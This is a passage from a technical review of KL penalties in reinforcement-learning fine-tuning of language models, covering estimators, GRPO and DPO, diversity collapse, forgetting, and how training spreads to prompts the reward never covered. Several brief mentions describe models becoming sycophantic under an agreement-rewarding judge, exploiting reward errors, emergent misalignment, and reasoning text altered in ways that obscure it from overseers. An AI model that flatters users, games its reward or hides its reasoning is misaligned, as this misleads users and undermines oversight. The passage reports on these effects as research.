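K1 in the reward gave better accuracy than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6 percent higher in relative terms on math and 19 percent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16 percent on math and 4 percent on the science subjects.

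Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients should be the default. The collapse of K3 in the reward strongly supports this conclusion, since that objective has no maximum. The comparison between the two stable configurations is harder to interpret, because the same β gives a penalty of different strength in each. At β = 0.1, a forward-KL penalty leaves far more wrong answers on most prompts than a reverse-KL penalty, even at its exact optimum, so some of the accuracy gap may come from the strength of the penalty and not from gradient bias. Lower values of β gave higher accuracy in both configurations, and in a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training with no penalty did best.

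The penalty was more useful when responses came from an older copy of the model, as they often do in large runs to save time. Shah and colleagues found that this kind of training was unstable without a penalty, but that using K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilized it at β = 0.005.

### Length normalization and clipping

The reward part of the update can also treat equally rewarded responses differently. GRPO, as DeepSeek-V3.2 uses it, averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses. If two correct responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens have the same advantage, each token of the short one is reinforced ten times as strongly. If both are wrong, each token of the long one is penalized a tenth as strongly. The updates therefore favor short correct answers and long wrong ones, although the reward ignores length.

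If K3 is in the loss and the policy treats each response as one choice, this bias affects the path of training but not the optimum. At the optimum, the reward and penalty terms cancel for each response separately, so they still cancel when both are divided by the response's length. Without a penalty, the path of training determines which correct responses the policy still produces.

*DAPO* (2025), a widely copied open recipe, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead. All tokens then have equal weight, and *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) explains that long responses therefore count in proportion to their length. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) says DAPO made this change for stability, since the old divisor can cause an unhealthy rise in entropy. DAPO also subtracts reward from overlong responses, so length directly affects the reward.

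Clipping limits how much one batch of samples can change the policy. When a response has an above-average reward, the code stops raising a token's probability once it is more than 1 + ε times what it was when the model generated the sample. With ε = 0.2, the code stops raising a token that started at 1 percent once it passes 1.2 percent, and one that started at 50 percent once it passes 60 percent. DAPO raises the upper limit to give rare tokens more room. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports setting ε to 10 because lower values cut off the updates for many tokens.

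Clipping can also make length matter if the code applies the limit to the change in probability of the whole response, as the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does. If every token becomes 0.1 percent more likely, a 100-token response becomes 1.1 times as likely and a 1,000-token response 2.7 times. With ε = 0.2, the upper limit is 1.2 times, so only the longer response would hit it.

Another reason DeepSeek put the penalty in the loss is that a penalty in the reward adds up over all the tokens and may discourage long reasoning. This is plausible when the reasoning is new, because small changes at thousands of tokens add up to a large divergence. But the total for a response is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so even a long response gets no penalty if it is as likely as it was under the reference model.

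### Replacing the reference model

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, was trained with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.001. Its developers also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. They explain that a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

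The run lasted 10,400 steps, or 26 periods of 400. If each period had reached the exact optimum for a reverse-KL penalty, the tilts would have compounded as in the earlier two-round example. The result would have been the tilted policy for β = 0.001/26, or about 0.00004. Responses with equal reward would still have kept their original odds relative to each other.

In real training, the policy drifts within each period, and replacing the reference makes that drift permanent. If the odds between two correct answers grow by 5 percent per period, they grow by a factor of 3.6 over 26 periods. The penalty never pulls them back to their original value, because it only measures divergence from the latest reference.

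*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in image generators. If the reference follows the policy too closely, the policy can drift repeatedly and come to exploit errors in the reward. The paper's remedy is a second penalty for moving away from the original pretrained model.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate a KL divergence at all. It solves the closed form for the reward:

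r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Zhu and colleagues use the same inversion and note that Z(x) is intractable, but it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

DPO needs only such differences. It assumes that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), replaces the rewards with the formula above, and adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If there are unlimited comparisons covering every response, and people choose with the assumed probabilities, the result is the tilted policy. Two equally good responses would each win half of their comparisons with each other, and the policy would keep the reference model's odds between them.

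A finite dataset determines much less about the policy. Suppose the reference model assigns three responses probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent, and people compare only the first two, choosing the first 75 percent of the time. At β = 1, the best fit makes the first response three times as likely as the second. Policies of 60, 20 and 20 percent, 30, 10 and 60 percent, or 3, 1 and 96 percent all fit equally well. The unrated response can therefore end up with nearly all the probability, and its share depends on how the network generalizes and when training stops.

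Many datasets also have only one judgment per pair. At any β, the fit then keeps improving as the winner's odds over the loser grow, no matter how large they already are. If the two responses were equally good, the judgment was effectively a coin toss, but fitting it still pushes their odds away from the reference value.

### Current practice

Developers disagree about whether to keep the penalty. In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001, and Vojnovic and Yun reported a default of 0.04 in Hugging Face's TRL training library. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on open base models, kept the penalty but divided by total tokens.

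*DAPO* (March 2025) dropped the KL penalty. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives as the reason that divergence from the initial model is acceptable when training for reasoning. DAPO still uses clipping, which limits how far the model moves from the policy that generated the latest samples but doesn't pull it back toward the reference model.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO, also removes the penalty. It notes that RLHF usually includes one because the reward model learned from the reference model's outputs and can become less reliable as the policy moves away from them. A fixed rule for checking answers doesn't have this problem. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model, and may improve performance. The argument about reliability is a good one for errors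 in the reward, but it doesn't address reward-neutral features.

Many later projects have also dropped the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long solutions, follows DAPO in leaving it out, and *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* uses DAPO as its baseline. *DeepTool* (2026), on reasoning with tools, includes a K3 penalty in its formula but sets β to 0. A model may therefore have been trained without a penalty even if its paper presents the standard GRPO objective.

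The training recipe for DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, keeps the corrected penalty but varies its strength by subject. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. The recipe also rewards short answers and consistent language on reasoning and agent tasks, so neither feature is reward-neutral on those tasks.

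## Experiments on diversity and retained skills

Experiments can show how far trained models are from the exact optimum. The most direct experiment reweights the reference model's responses and compares them with the trained policy's.

### The reweighting test

The tilted policy is a reweighted reference model, so researchers can estimate it without any training. They sample many responses to a prompt from the reference model, score them with the reward used in training, and weight each by exp(r/β). They can then compare how often a feature appears in the weighted sample, which estimates its frequency at the optimum, with how often it appears in samples from the trained policy.

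With a pass/fail reward, a researcher can easily compare the trained policy with the tilted policy without knowing β, because all correct responses have the same weight. Suppose that 240 of 300 correct responses from the reference model are formal, and 285 of 300 from the trained policy are. The tilted policy would be formal in 80 percent of its correct responses, but the trained policy is formal in 95 percent, so training has added 15 percentage points that the formula does not account for.

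With a graded reward, a few high-scoring responses can dominate the weighted sample. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, N weighted responses have an effective sample size of about N exp(−σ²/β²), meaning they are as informative as that many unweighted ones. For a pool of 8,192, this is about 3,000 when β = σ, 150 when β = σ/2, and 1 when β = σ/3. In the summarization runs of Ziegler and colleagues, β was at most σ/10, so simple reweighting could not test those models.

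In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) applied the reweighting to 8,192 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, for each of 128 prompts. They weighted the responses by the exponentiated scores of reward models trained on varying amounts of preference data, and measured the reweighted policy's quality with a much larger reward model. They found that quality grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons used in training. They call the reweighted policy an idealized form of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, and leave tests with actual policy training to future work.

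Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, avoided sampling error by allowing only two answers. Their model answered trivia questions after a user stated a wrong belief, and could give either the correct answer or the user's. They read both probabilities directly from the model and calculated the tilted policy for a judge that rewards agreement. At β = 0.25, the error rate rose from 3.1 to 37.7 percent. This calculation shows exactly how sycophantic the optimum would be, but again there is no trained policy to compare it with.

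Researchers have fully compared trained policies with the calculated target on toy problems. Dandapanthula and colleagues report that fine-tuning reached the target to numerical precision when the set of outputs was small and finite. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a policy over 100 possible tokens for 3,000 steps, and equally rewarded answers ended up with the same odds as in the reference model, about 15 to 1. The policy started with all tokens equally likely, so this preference must have come from the KL penalty. Someone may have made the same comparison for a language model that writes free text, but studies of diversity and forgetting usually report less direct measurements.

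### Choosing between 1 and 2

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 uniformly at random and to write its choice in a set format. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else earned 0. They trained with several values of β, starting at 0.001, and several random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving the same number nearly every time. That number was usually 1, which the original model also favored.

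This result agrees with the closed form only if the original model strongly favored 1. If its odds in favor of 1 were 50 to 1, a policy that almost always answers 1 matches it closely, but if they were only 2 to 1, training destroyed most of the diversity. A run that settled on 2 is easier to interpret because it reversed the original preference, which no tilted policy can do when the rewards are equal.

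Other runs added the reward bonus for rare correct answers described earlier, which makes 1 and 2 equally likely at the optimum. Many of these runs ended up giving the two numbers almost equally often while still getting the format right. Changing the optimum therefore changed the result of training, even with a weak penalty. This suggests that the original model's preference caused at least part of the collapse in the runs without the bonus.

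The second of their language tasks used a graded reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a learned reward model, then generated ten responses to each creative test prompt.

| Measure on the test prompts | Before training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct kinds of answer in ten responses | 4.01 | 3.96 |
| Variety of wording | 0.413 | 0.497 |
| Variety of meaning | 0.220 | 0.193 |

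The number of distinct answers changed little relative to its standard error of about 0.25. Wording became more varied and meaning somewhat less varied, so a study could report a gain or a loss of diversity depending on its measure. Exact ties are rare under a learned reward, so the closed form doesn't predict that any of these numbers will stay the same.

### Counting distinct solutions

A better test needs many answers with the same reward and a reliable way to tell them apart. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of five kinds of problem in which every correct solution earns the same reward. Its checkers identify whether a response is correct and which solution it uses. One kind of problem asks for an arithmetic expression that makes 18 from the numbers 3, 6 and 9, so 3 + 6 + 9 and 6 × 9 / 3 are both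 correct. The others involve coloring a graph, writing a Python function that returns factors, choosing steps to solve an equation, and choosing ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits.

Their diversity measure is the probability that two correct responses to the same prompt use different solutions:

PCMD = 1 − Σ_c q_c²

Here q_c is the share of correct responses that use solution c, and PCMD stands for pairwise correct-mode diversity. If three solutions have shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent, PCMD is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34. The effective number of equally common solutions is 1/(1 − PCMD), or about 1.5 in this example. A count of the distinct correct solutions in eight samples tends to rise as a model becomes more accurate. PCMD avoids this problem by ignoring wrong answers, but it is undefined for a prompt with fewer than two correct responses.

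PCMD is well suited to testing the closed form because the tilted policy preserves the relative probabilities of correct responses. At the exact optimum, PCMD on every training prompt would be the same as before training, for any β. Comparing PCMD before and after training is therefore a condensed form of the reweighting test. The comparison can miss a change in which one solution replaces another but the overall spread stays the same. d'Aliberti and colleagues measured PCMD on 128 new prompts per task, so their results also depend on how training generalizes.

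d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B without a penalty, using three reinforcement learning methods on each of the five tasks. Diversity, measured by PCMD, fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python task, the model solved 73 of the 128 test prompts in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards. Averaged over tasks, PCMD fell by about 99 percent in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 51 to 65 percent in two larger ones. The researchers rechecked 30 training runs on two of the tasks, using 64 new responses per prompt. PCMD had fallen in all 30, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation.

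The smallest model stopped producing varied responses even on prompts it couldn't solve. On the Python task, eight responses to a prompt contained 7.99 different texts on average before training. After training, the eight responses to each prompt were identical, although the model solved only about 17 percent of the prompts in most runs. In the softmax model with separate logits, by contrast, the probabilities of wrong answers to a prompt even out. The difference is probably because a real network shares its parameters across prompts, so reinforcing one function on the prompts it solves makes that function more likely on the others.

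The strongest commercial models also concentrate on few solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 1,024 graph-coloring requests correctly at the third difficulty level, but two correct answers to the same problem were identical 95.1 percent of the time. In several tasks, asking 512 times still missed most of the known solutions. These measurements don't include versions of the models from before reinforcement learning, so they can't show how much of the concentration came from that stage. A model may already have strongly favored one solution before it, or a reasoning model may work through the options in a fixed order and stop at the first solution.

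### Adding the penalty

d'Aliberti and colleagues also trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty toward its starting point, using six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. They compared it with their own method, replay, which stores one example of each correct solution found so far and keeps training on all of them equally. The next table has their results for two tasks at β = 0.3. Pass@8 is the probability that at least one of eight responses is correct.

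| Task and training | PCMD | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Snack planning, before training | 0.91 | – |
| Snack planning, no penalty | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Snack planning, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| Snack planning, replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| Equation steps, no penalty | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Equation steps, β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| Equation steps, replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

The no-penalty rows come from other runs in the same paper, so small differences between rows mean little.

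On snack planning, the results match the closed form's prediction. The effective number of solutions was about 11 before training, about 14 after training with the KL penalty, and 1 after training without it. The penalized model was also much more successful than the unpenalized one, in part because eight varied attempts are more likely to include a correct answer than eight copies of one attempt.

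On the equation task, the same penalty cut pass@8 to 0.207, less than half of its value without the penalty. The tilted policy need not have such a low pass@8. At β = 0.3 it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 28, so if the original model gets a prompt right 5 percent of the time, the tilted policy would get it right 60 percent of the time, and its pass@8 would be over 99 percent. So either the original model almost never solves most of these problems, or training ended far from the optimum. The original model's accuracy on each prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

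The sweep suggests that many runs ended far from the optimum. Averaged over the three tasks where the original model's diversity was measurable, PCMD rose as β increased, whereas at the optimum it would be the same for every β. The pattern fits the earlier calculation for softmax gradient flow, in which a weak penalty takes a very long time to restore lost proportions, and these runs lasted only 3,072 updates.

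Replay can make a rare solution common once the model has found it, whereas the penalty can only pull a policy back toward the reference model's existing variety. In the graph-coloring task, replay did better than any tested value of β on diversity and success taken together. A developer who wants varied answers might reasonably prefer replay, but it replaces the reference model's proportions with roughly equal ones, so a high PCMD after replay isn't evidence of inheritance.

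### Success within many attempts

Most math benchmarks check only the final answer, so they can't distinguish between correct methods. They can still show whether a model has lost the ability to solve problems it used to solve occasionally. A model that solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts has an 81 percent chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. If training lowers its accuracy on that problem to 1 percent, the chance falls to 28 percent, even if its average accuracy over all problems has risen.

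With a pass/fail reward, the tilted policy is at least as accurate as the reference model on every training prompt, so it is also at least as likely to succeed within any given number of attempts. If that success rate falls after training, the cause must be a missing KL penalty, a run that didn't reach the optimum, or the way training generalized to new problems.

d'Aliberti and colleagues compared success within 32 attempts before and after training with Dr. GRPO, which has no KL penalty.

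| Benchmark | Before training | After Dr. GRPO | With replay added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.4% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| AMC23 | 87.5% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 62.8% | 54.6% | 62.0% |
| Minerva | 47.4% | 49.1% | 54.0% |
| AIME24 | 36.7% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| AIME25 | 20.0% | 21.1% | 21.7% |

The success rate fell on four of the six benchmarks, but only the drops on AMC23 and OlympiadBench are large. Each AIME contest has 30 problems, so the drop on AIME24 amounts to a single problem. The same evaluation included MaxRL, another unpenalized method, which gives successes more weight when they are rare. It scored 85 percent on AMC23, close to the original model, although this was a single run. Training without the penalty therefore does not always lose occasional successes, and the loss may depend on how the training method treats rare ones.

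### Whether training on one task erases others

Training a network on a new task often damages abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the forgetting caused by reinforcement learning with that caused by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate supplied answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on math, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no explicit KL penalty.

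The experiments measured forgetting in the language models with six standard benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks, covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. Dozens of models were trained with different settings, and the methods were compared by the best combinations of new and old performance each could reach. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the models improved at the new task. Supervised fine-tuning also improved performance on the new task, but it substantially lowered scores on the old benchmarks, especially in math.

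They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. The best predictor was the forward KL from the original model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. A curve fitted to this KL explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting (R²) among the language models. It explained 96 percent in a toy problem, where a small network had to classify a handwritten digit as odd or even by naming any digit of the same parity. In the toy problem, reverse KL explained nearly as much, at 93 percent, and the size of the change in the network's weights explained much less, at 34 to 58 percent.

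The toy problem also tests whether reinforcement learning finds the nearest correct policy. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the distribution of labels that is always correct and has the smallest KL divergence from the original network. If the KL is the reverse KL, this distribution is the same as the filtered model's. For an even digit, for example, it keeps the original network's relative probabilities for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. If forgetting depends on KL divergence, reinforcement learning ended up further from the original network than necessary. This suggests that the conclusion of Theorem 5.2 in the same paper doesn't carry over to this network. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because a small neural network need not meet the theorem's conditions.

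Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2026) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained models to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or solve arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then measured the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, including two safety tests. When Llama-3.1-8B learned arithmetic puzzles with GRPO, it gained 60 points on the puzzles, and its average accuracy on the other tasks did not fall. With supervised fine-tuning, it gained 26 points on the puzzles and lost an average of 36 on the other tasks.

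These experiments normally used a KL penalty with β = 0.05, but removing it made little difference except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. The penalty therefore can't be the main reason the old skills survived, and neither study's retention results are good evidence for the closed form.

Chen and colleagues attribute the retention to on-policy data, meaning responses that the current model has just written. They also tested supervised training on correct answers that the model wrote before training began. These answers are samples from the filtered model, so the toy result above might suggest that training on them causes very little forgetting. The table compares this method with two others by forward KL on the new task and average percentage points lost on the other tasks.

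| Model and new task | Its own earlier correct answers | A larger model's correct answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, MMLU | KL 39.3, lost 34.6 | KL 48.4, lost 28.9 | KL 4.1, lost 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | KL 796.7, lost 25.3 | KL 1,254.7, lost 24.2 | KL 70.6, gained 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | KL 3.0, lost 14.0 | KL 9.2, lost 11.9 | KL 0.4, lost 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | KL 896.1, lost 19.5 | KL 846.6, lost 29.5 | KL 34.9, lost 0.9 |

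Training on the model's own earlier answers caused severe forgetting. The most plausible explanation for the difference from the toy result is that the dataset had at most five responses per prompt, and five long texts represent the filtered model very poorly. A network that fits those texts closely can move far from the distribution they came from. In the toy problem, each answer was a single digit, so the labels could represent the whole distribution. Generating new correct answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting, even though the training was still supervised.

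The table also weakens the case for KL as a general predictor of forgetting. Qwen's KL was more than ten times as large when it learned Countdown with GRPO as when it learned MMLU from its own earlier answers, yet it lost 0.9 points instead of 14. Across the models, methods and tasks in this comparison, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27 percent of the variation. This isn't directly comparable with the 71 percent that Shenfeld and colleagues report, which comes from a curve fitted to different experiments. KL adds up over the tokens in a response, so the same value may mean different things for a long puzzle solution and a short multiple-choice answer. On each task in the table, though, GRPO had both the smallest KL and the least forgetting.

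Chen and colleagues use a simple simulation to explain why on-policy training might preserve old skills. They represent a model as two bell curves, one for existing knowledge and one for the new task. Minimizing the reverse KL, which corresponds to reinforcement learning, moved the second curve to its target and left the first almost unchanged, whereas minimizing the forward KL, which corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, took probability away from the first. But when the model was a single curve, the reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than the forward KL. The explanation therefore depends on old and new skills being fairly separate inside the model, which the simulation assumes.

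Benchmark scores are a coarse proxy for an inherited distribution. A model that scores 60 percent before and after training may be getting different questions right, or may have gone from many ways of explaining an answer to one. On the Python task, d'Aliberti and colleagues found several training methods that produced high success rates with only one solution per prompt, a collapse that an accuracy benchmark would not have detected. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean an ability is lost, since Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that a little retraining can bring back abilities that seemed lost.

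Another test, AlpacaEval, comes closer to general behavior by measuring how often a judge prefers a model's conversational replies to those of GPT-4. Llama-3.1-8B won 41.6 percent of these comparisons originally and 42.0 percent after reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, but none after supervised fine-tuning on the same puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B won 36.5 percent originally, 34.6 percent after reinforcement learning, and 0.4 percent after supervised fine-tuning. The puzzle reward ignores conversation, so reinforcement learning left much of the models' unrewarded behavior usable. But a win rate would also stay the same if the model switched to another style of reply that the judge liked equally well.

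## Experiments on prompts the reward never covered

The closed form applies to each prompt separately, and both terms of the objective are averages over the training prompts. If a developer trains only on algebra, neither the reward nor the penalty depends on what the model writes when asked for a poem. Any policy that follows the formula on every algebra prompt therefore maximizes the objective, whether it responds to other prompts as the reference model would or with gibberish.

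Whether the poems change therefore depends on how the policy stores its behavior. A lookup table with separate logits for each prompt would get no gradient on the poetry prompts, so it would keep the reference model's distribution on them. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on algebra can change its poems.

### How an update on one prompt changes another

Suppose the model writes a response y to a training prompt x, and y has advantage A. With learning rate η, the policy-gradient step changes the weights by η A ∇log π(y|x). To first order, the log-probability of a response y′ to another prompt x′ changes by

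Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η A ⟨∇log π(y′|x′), ∇log π(y|x)⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and sums the results. It is positive when the weight changes that make y more likely also make y′ more likely. In a lookup table, each prompt has separate weights, so the inner product is zero for two different prompts.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives a token-by-token version. One part of the inner product depends only on how similar the model's internal features are in the two contexts. The average cosine similarity between different samples was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, and the lowest value was still positive. When the features have a positive inner product, this part of a rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other token in any second context. Through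 this part, rewarding "therefore" in an algebra solution also pushes toward "therefore" in a poem, although the rest of the inner product may cancel the push.

The formula covers a single small step, but the gradients change during training. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) tracked the matrix of these inner products while fine-tuning language models. The matrix changed in magnitude but barely in direction, and its cosine similarity to the initial matrix stayed above 0.99. This suggests that the pattern of influence at the start of fine-tuning is a fair guide to the later pattern.

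Training on one prompt can change behavior on prompts the reward never covered. In a small example, the log-odds of English over French on prompt x are a + b_x, where all prompts share a and each has its own b_x. These parameters start at zero, so each language has a probability of 50 percent. Training on one prompt then raises English to 90 percent there, or odds of 9 to 1. Because a and that prompt's b_x get the same gradient, each contributes half of the change in log-odds. The untrained prompts share only the change in a, so their odds of English rise to 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

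With 100 training prompts that all push equally toward English, the shared number gets 100 times the gradient of each separate number. When the training prompts reach 90 percent English, the untrained prompts are at almost 90 percent too.

### The two-character experiment

Barzdukas and colleagues built a model in which this kind of sharing is easy to see. They began each multiple-choice science question with one of two tags, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They then invented two characters, Alice, who answers correctly on A and refuses on B, and Bob, who does the reverse. Each response opens with the character's name.

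The first stage used supervised learning to fine-tune Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on 1,500 transcripts covering 375 questions with every combination of tag and character. Afterwards the model opened as Alice and as Bob about half the time each, whichever tag it saw, and its accuracy was 0.40 on both sets.

The second stage was GRPO on 480 questions, all with tag A. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the name. The probability of opening as Alice rose to nearly 1. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original Gemma model's 0.65, while accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to 0. The questions were the same under both tags, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed for B. Training on B instead of A had the opposite effect.

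Although Alice's share doubled, accuracy on A did not. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the shortfall to their scoring, which used only the model's most likely response to each question and so magnified small imbalances between the names. In preliminary runs with ordinary sampling, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

One can read the result as inference about a hidden variable. Before the second stage, the model is roughly a mixture

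π(y|x) = w π_Alice(y|x) + (1 − w) π_Bob(y|x)

with w = 0.5 on every prompt. Only Alice answers A questions correctly, so a correct answer to one is conclusive evidence for Alice. If the same character writes every response, w goes to 1 everywhere, and the model refuses on B.

This inference goes further than the Bayesian reading of the closed form. The fine-tuned model picks a name afresh for each response, so Alice answering one question correctly is no evidence about who will answer the next. Filtering applies to each training prompt separately, so it would make the model always answer as Alice on A prompts and leave it evenly split on B prompts. The inference also requires assuming that one character writes every response. That assumption didn't come from the reward, so it must have come from how the network represents the characters.

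In a larger version with six tags and twenty characters, sharing also made the model depart from the formula on the training prompts. Each character answers on three tags and refuses on the other three, and its name lists the tags it answers. On any given tag, ten of the twenty answer correctly and their correct answers earn equal reward, so the tilted policy would keep all ten in their original proportions. Barzdukas and colleagues trained on tags A, D and F, and the model became the character ADF nearly every time. Accuracy rose to about 60 percent on those three tags and fell to 0 on the others.

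ADF is the only character that answers on all three training tags. A policy that chose its character separately for each tag could have used many names and earned just as much reward. Training settled on ADF because a preference learned on one tag carried over to the others, and only ADF was favored on all three.

The two-character result held across models and without the tags. Accuracy on the untrained set also fell to 0 in Qwen, Llama and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. In another version, the researchers removed the tags and used science questions for one set and reading-comprehension questions for the other. Training on the reading questions raised reading accuracy from 17 to 34 percent and cut science accuracy from 37 percent to 0.

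The setup is still very artificial. Barzdukas and colleagues built the link between character and refusal into the model themselves, and made it almost perfect. The model also has to commit to a name in its first few words, and everything after that follows from the name. They don't expect natural failures to look much like this, and they found it hard to relax several of the simplifications at once. The experiment shows that a reward on one set of prompts can destroy performance on another, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary training does so.

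### Correlation and shared parameters

Unscored text can change because it correlates with the reward, as in the earlier formality example, or because it shares parameters with scored text. The closed form predicts the first effect but leaves out the second.

Barzdukas and colleagues ran another experiment that lets us separate the two, using the language of the model's reasoning in place of the names. English reasoning led to correct answers on A and refusals on B, and Chinese reasoning did the reverse. The researchers then ran GRPO on B alone, with a KL penalty at β = 0.04 and a reward that checked only the final answer.

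Their measurements before this stage are enough to estimate the tilted policy. On B, 42 percent of responses used Chinese, and 88 percent of those were correct, compared with at most 2 percent of English responses. Chinese responses therefore made up roughly 97 percent of the correct ones. At β = 0.04, the tilted policy is nearly identical to the filtered model, so it would use Chinese about 97 percent of the time.

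| Prompts | Chinese before | Prompt-by-prompt prediction | Chinese after |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, used in training | 42% | about 97% | 97% |
| A, not used in training | 40% | 40% | 95% |

Correlation accounts for essentially all of the change on the training prompts, but none of it on the other prompts, because the reward was never applied to them and a lookup table would have stayed at 40 percent. Accuracy on A fell from 55 to 11 percent because the model had learned to refuse those questions when reasoning in Chinese. The KL penalty was on throughout, but it measured divergence only on B.

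The two routes can also operate together within a single response. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that scoring only a model's final outputs can change its reasoning text through both.

Before training starts, a developer can use the reweighting test to detect the effect of correlation, but predicting the effect of shared parameters requires the gradients or a trial run.

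### Spread in less artificial settings

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied questions about everyday decisions on which two cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, favor different answers. They trained models to prefer one value and kept all questions about work and family out of training. The models shifted toward that value about as strongly on work and family questions as on new questions from the trained topics. The English and French example with many training prompts shows the same pattern.

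The spread appeared under supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and RLHF. For RLHF, Dierking and colleagues calculated the expected reward and the KL divergence exactly over the listed answers, so neither sampling noise nor a faulty penalty estimator can explain the result.

Training also damaged abilities that it never scored. The models became worse at arguing for the other side when told to, and at recognizing which of two answers expressed that side. For the same number of training steps, a weaker KL penalty made the models even worse at arguing for the other side. In Llama-3.1, supervised fine-tuning reduced both abilities to near zero. A small amount of training on recognition questions brought both back above 90 percent, and the model mostly kept its new default. The quick recovery suggests that the abilities were suppressed rather than erased, although the similar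 wording of the two tasks' instructions may have helped.

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared the model's internal activations before and after such training. The shifts on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts overlapped moderately to strongly, a sign that the training changed something the two kinds of prompt share inside the network.

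Changes don't always spread this far. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained an OLMo 3 model on 100 math prompts with random rewards. Every response gets the same reward on average, so with any KL penalty the exact optimum is the reference model, and any lasting change must come from the training process. Accuracy on grade-school math fell from 86 to about 32 percent, while general knowledge fell only from about 65 to 62 percent and instruction following from about 79 to 77 percent. When they used 10,000 prompts from many subjects instead, all three scores collapsed. As far as benchmarks can show, the damage stayed mostly in the areas the prompts covered.

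### A KL penalty on unrelated prompts

If the objective is silent about some prompts, a developer can add them to the penalty without adding them to the reward:

E_train[r] − β KL_train − λ KL_other

KL_other is the average divergence from the reference model on a separate set of prompts, and λ is its weight. In the English and French example, suppose this penalty is strong enough to hold eight other prompts at 50 percent English. It does so partly by pulling the shared number back, so when the one training prompt reaches 90 percent English, a prompt in neither set is at 55 percent instead of 75. With 100 training prompts and 100 penalized ones, a prompt in neither set still reaches 75 percent, so the effect depends on how many prompts are penalized relative to the number of training prompts.

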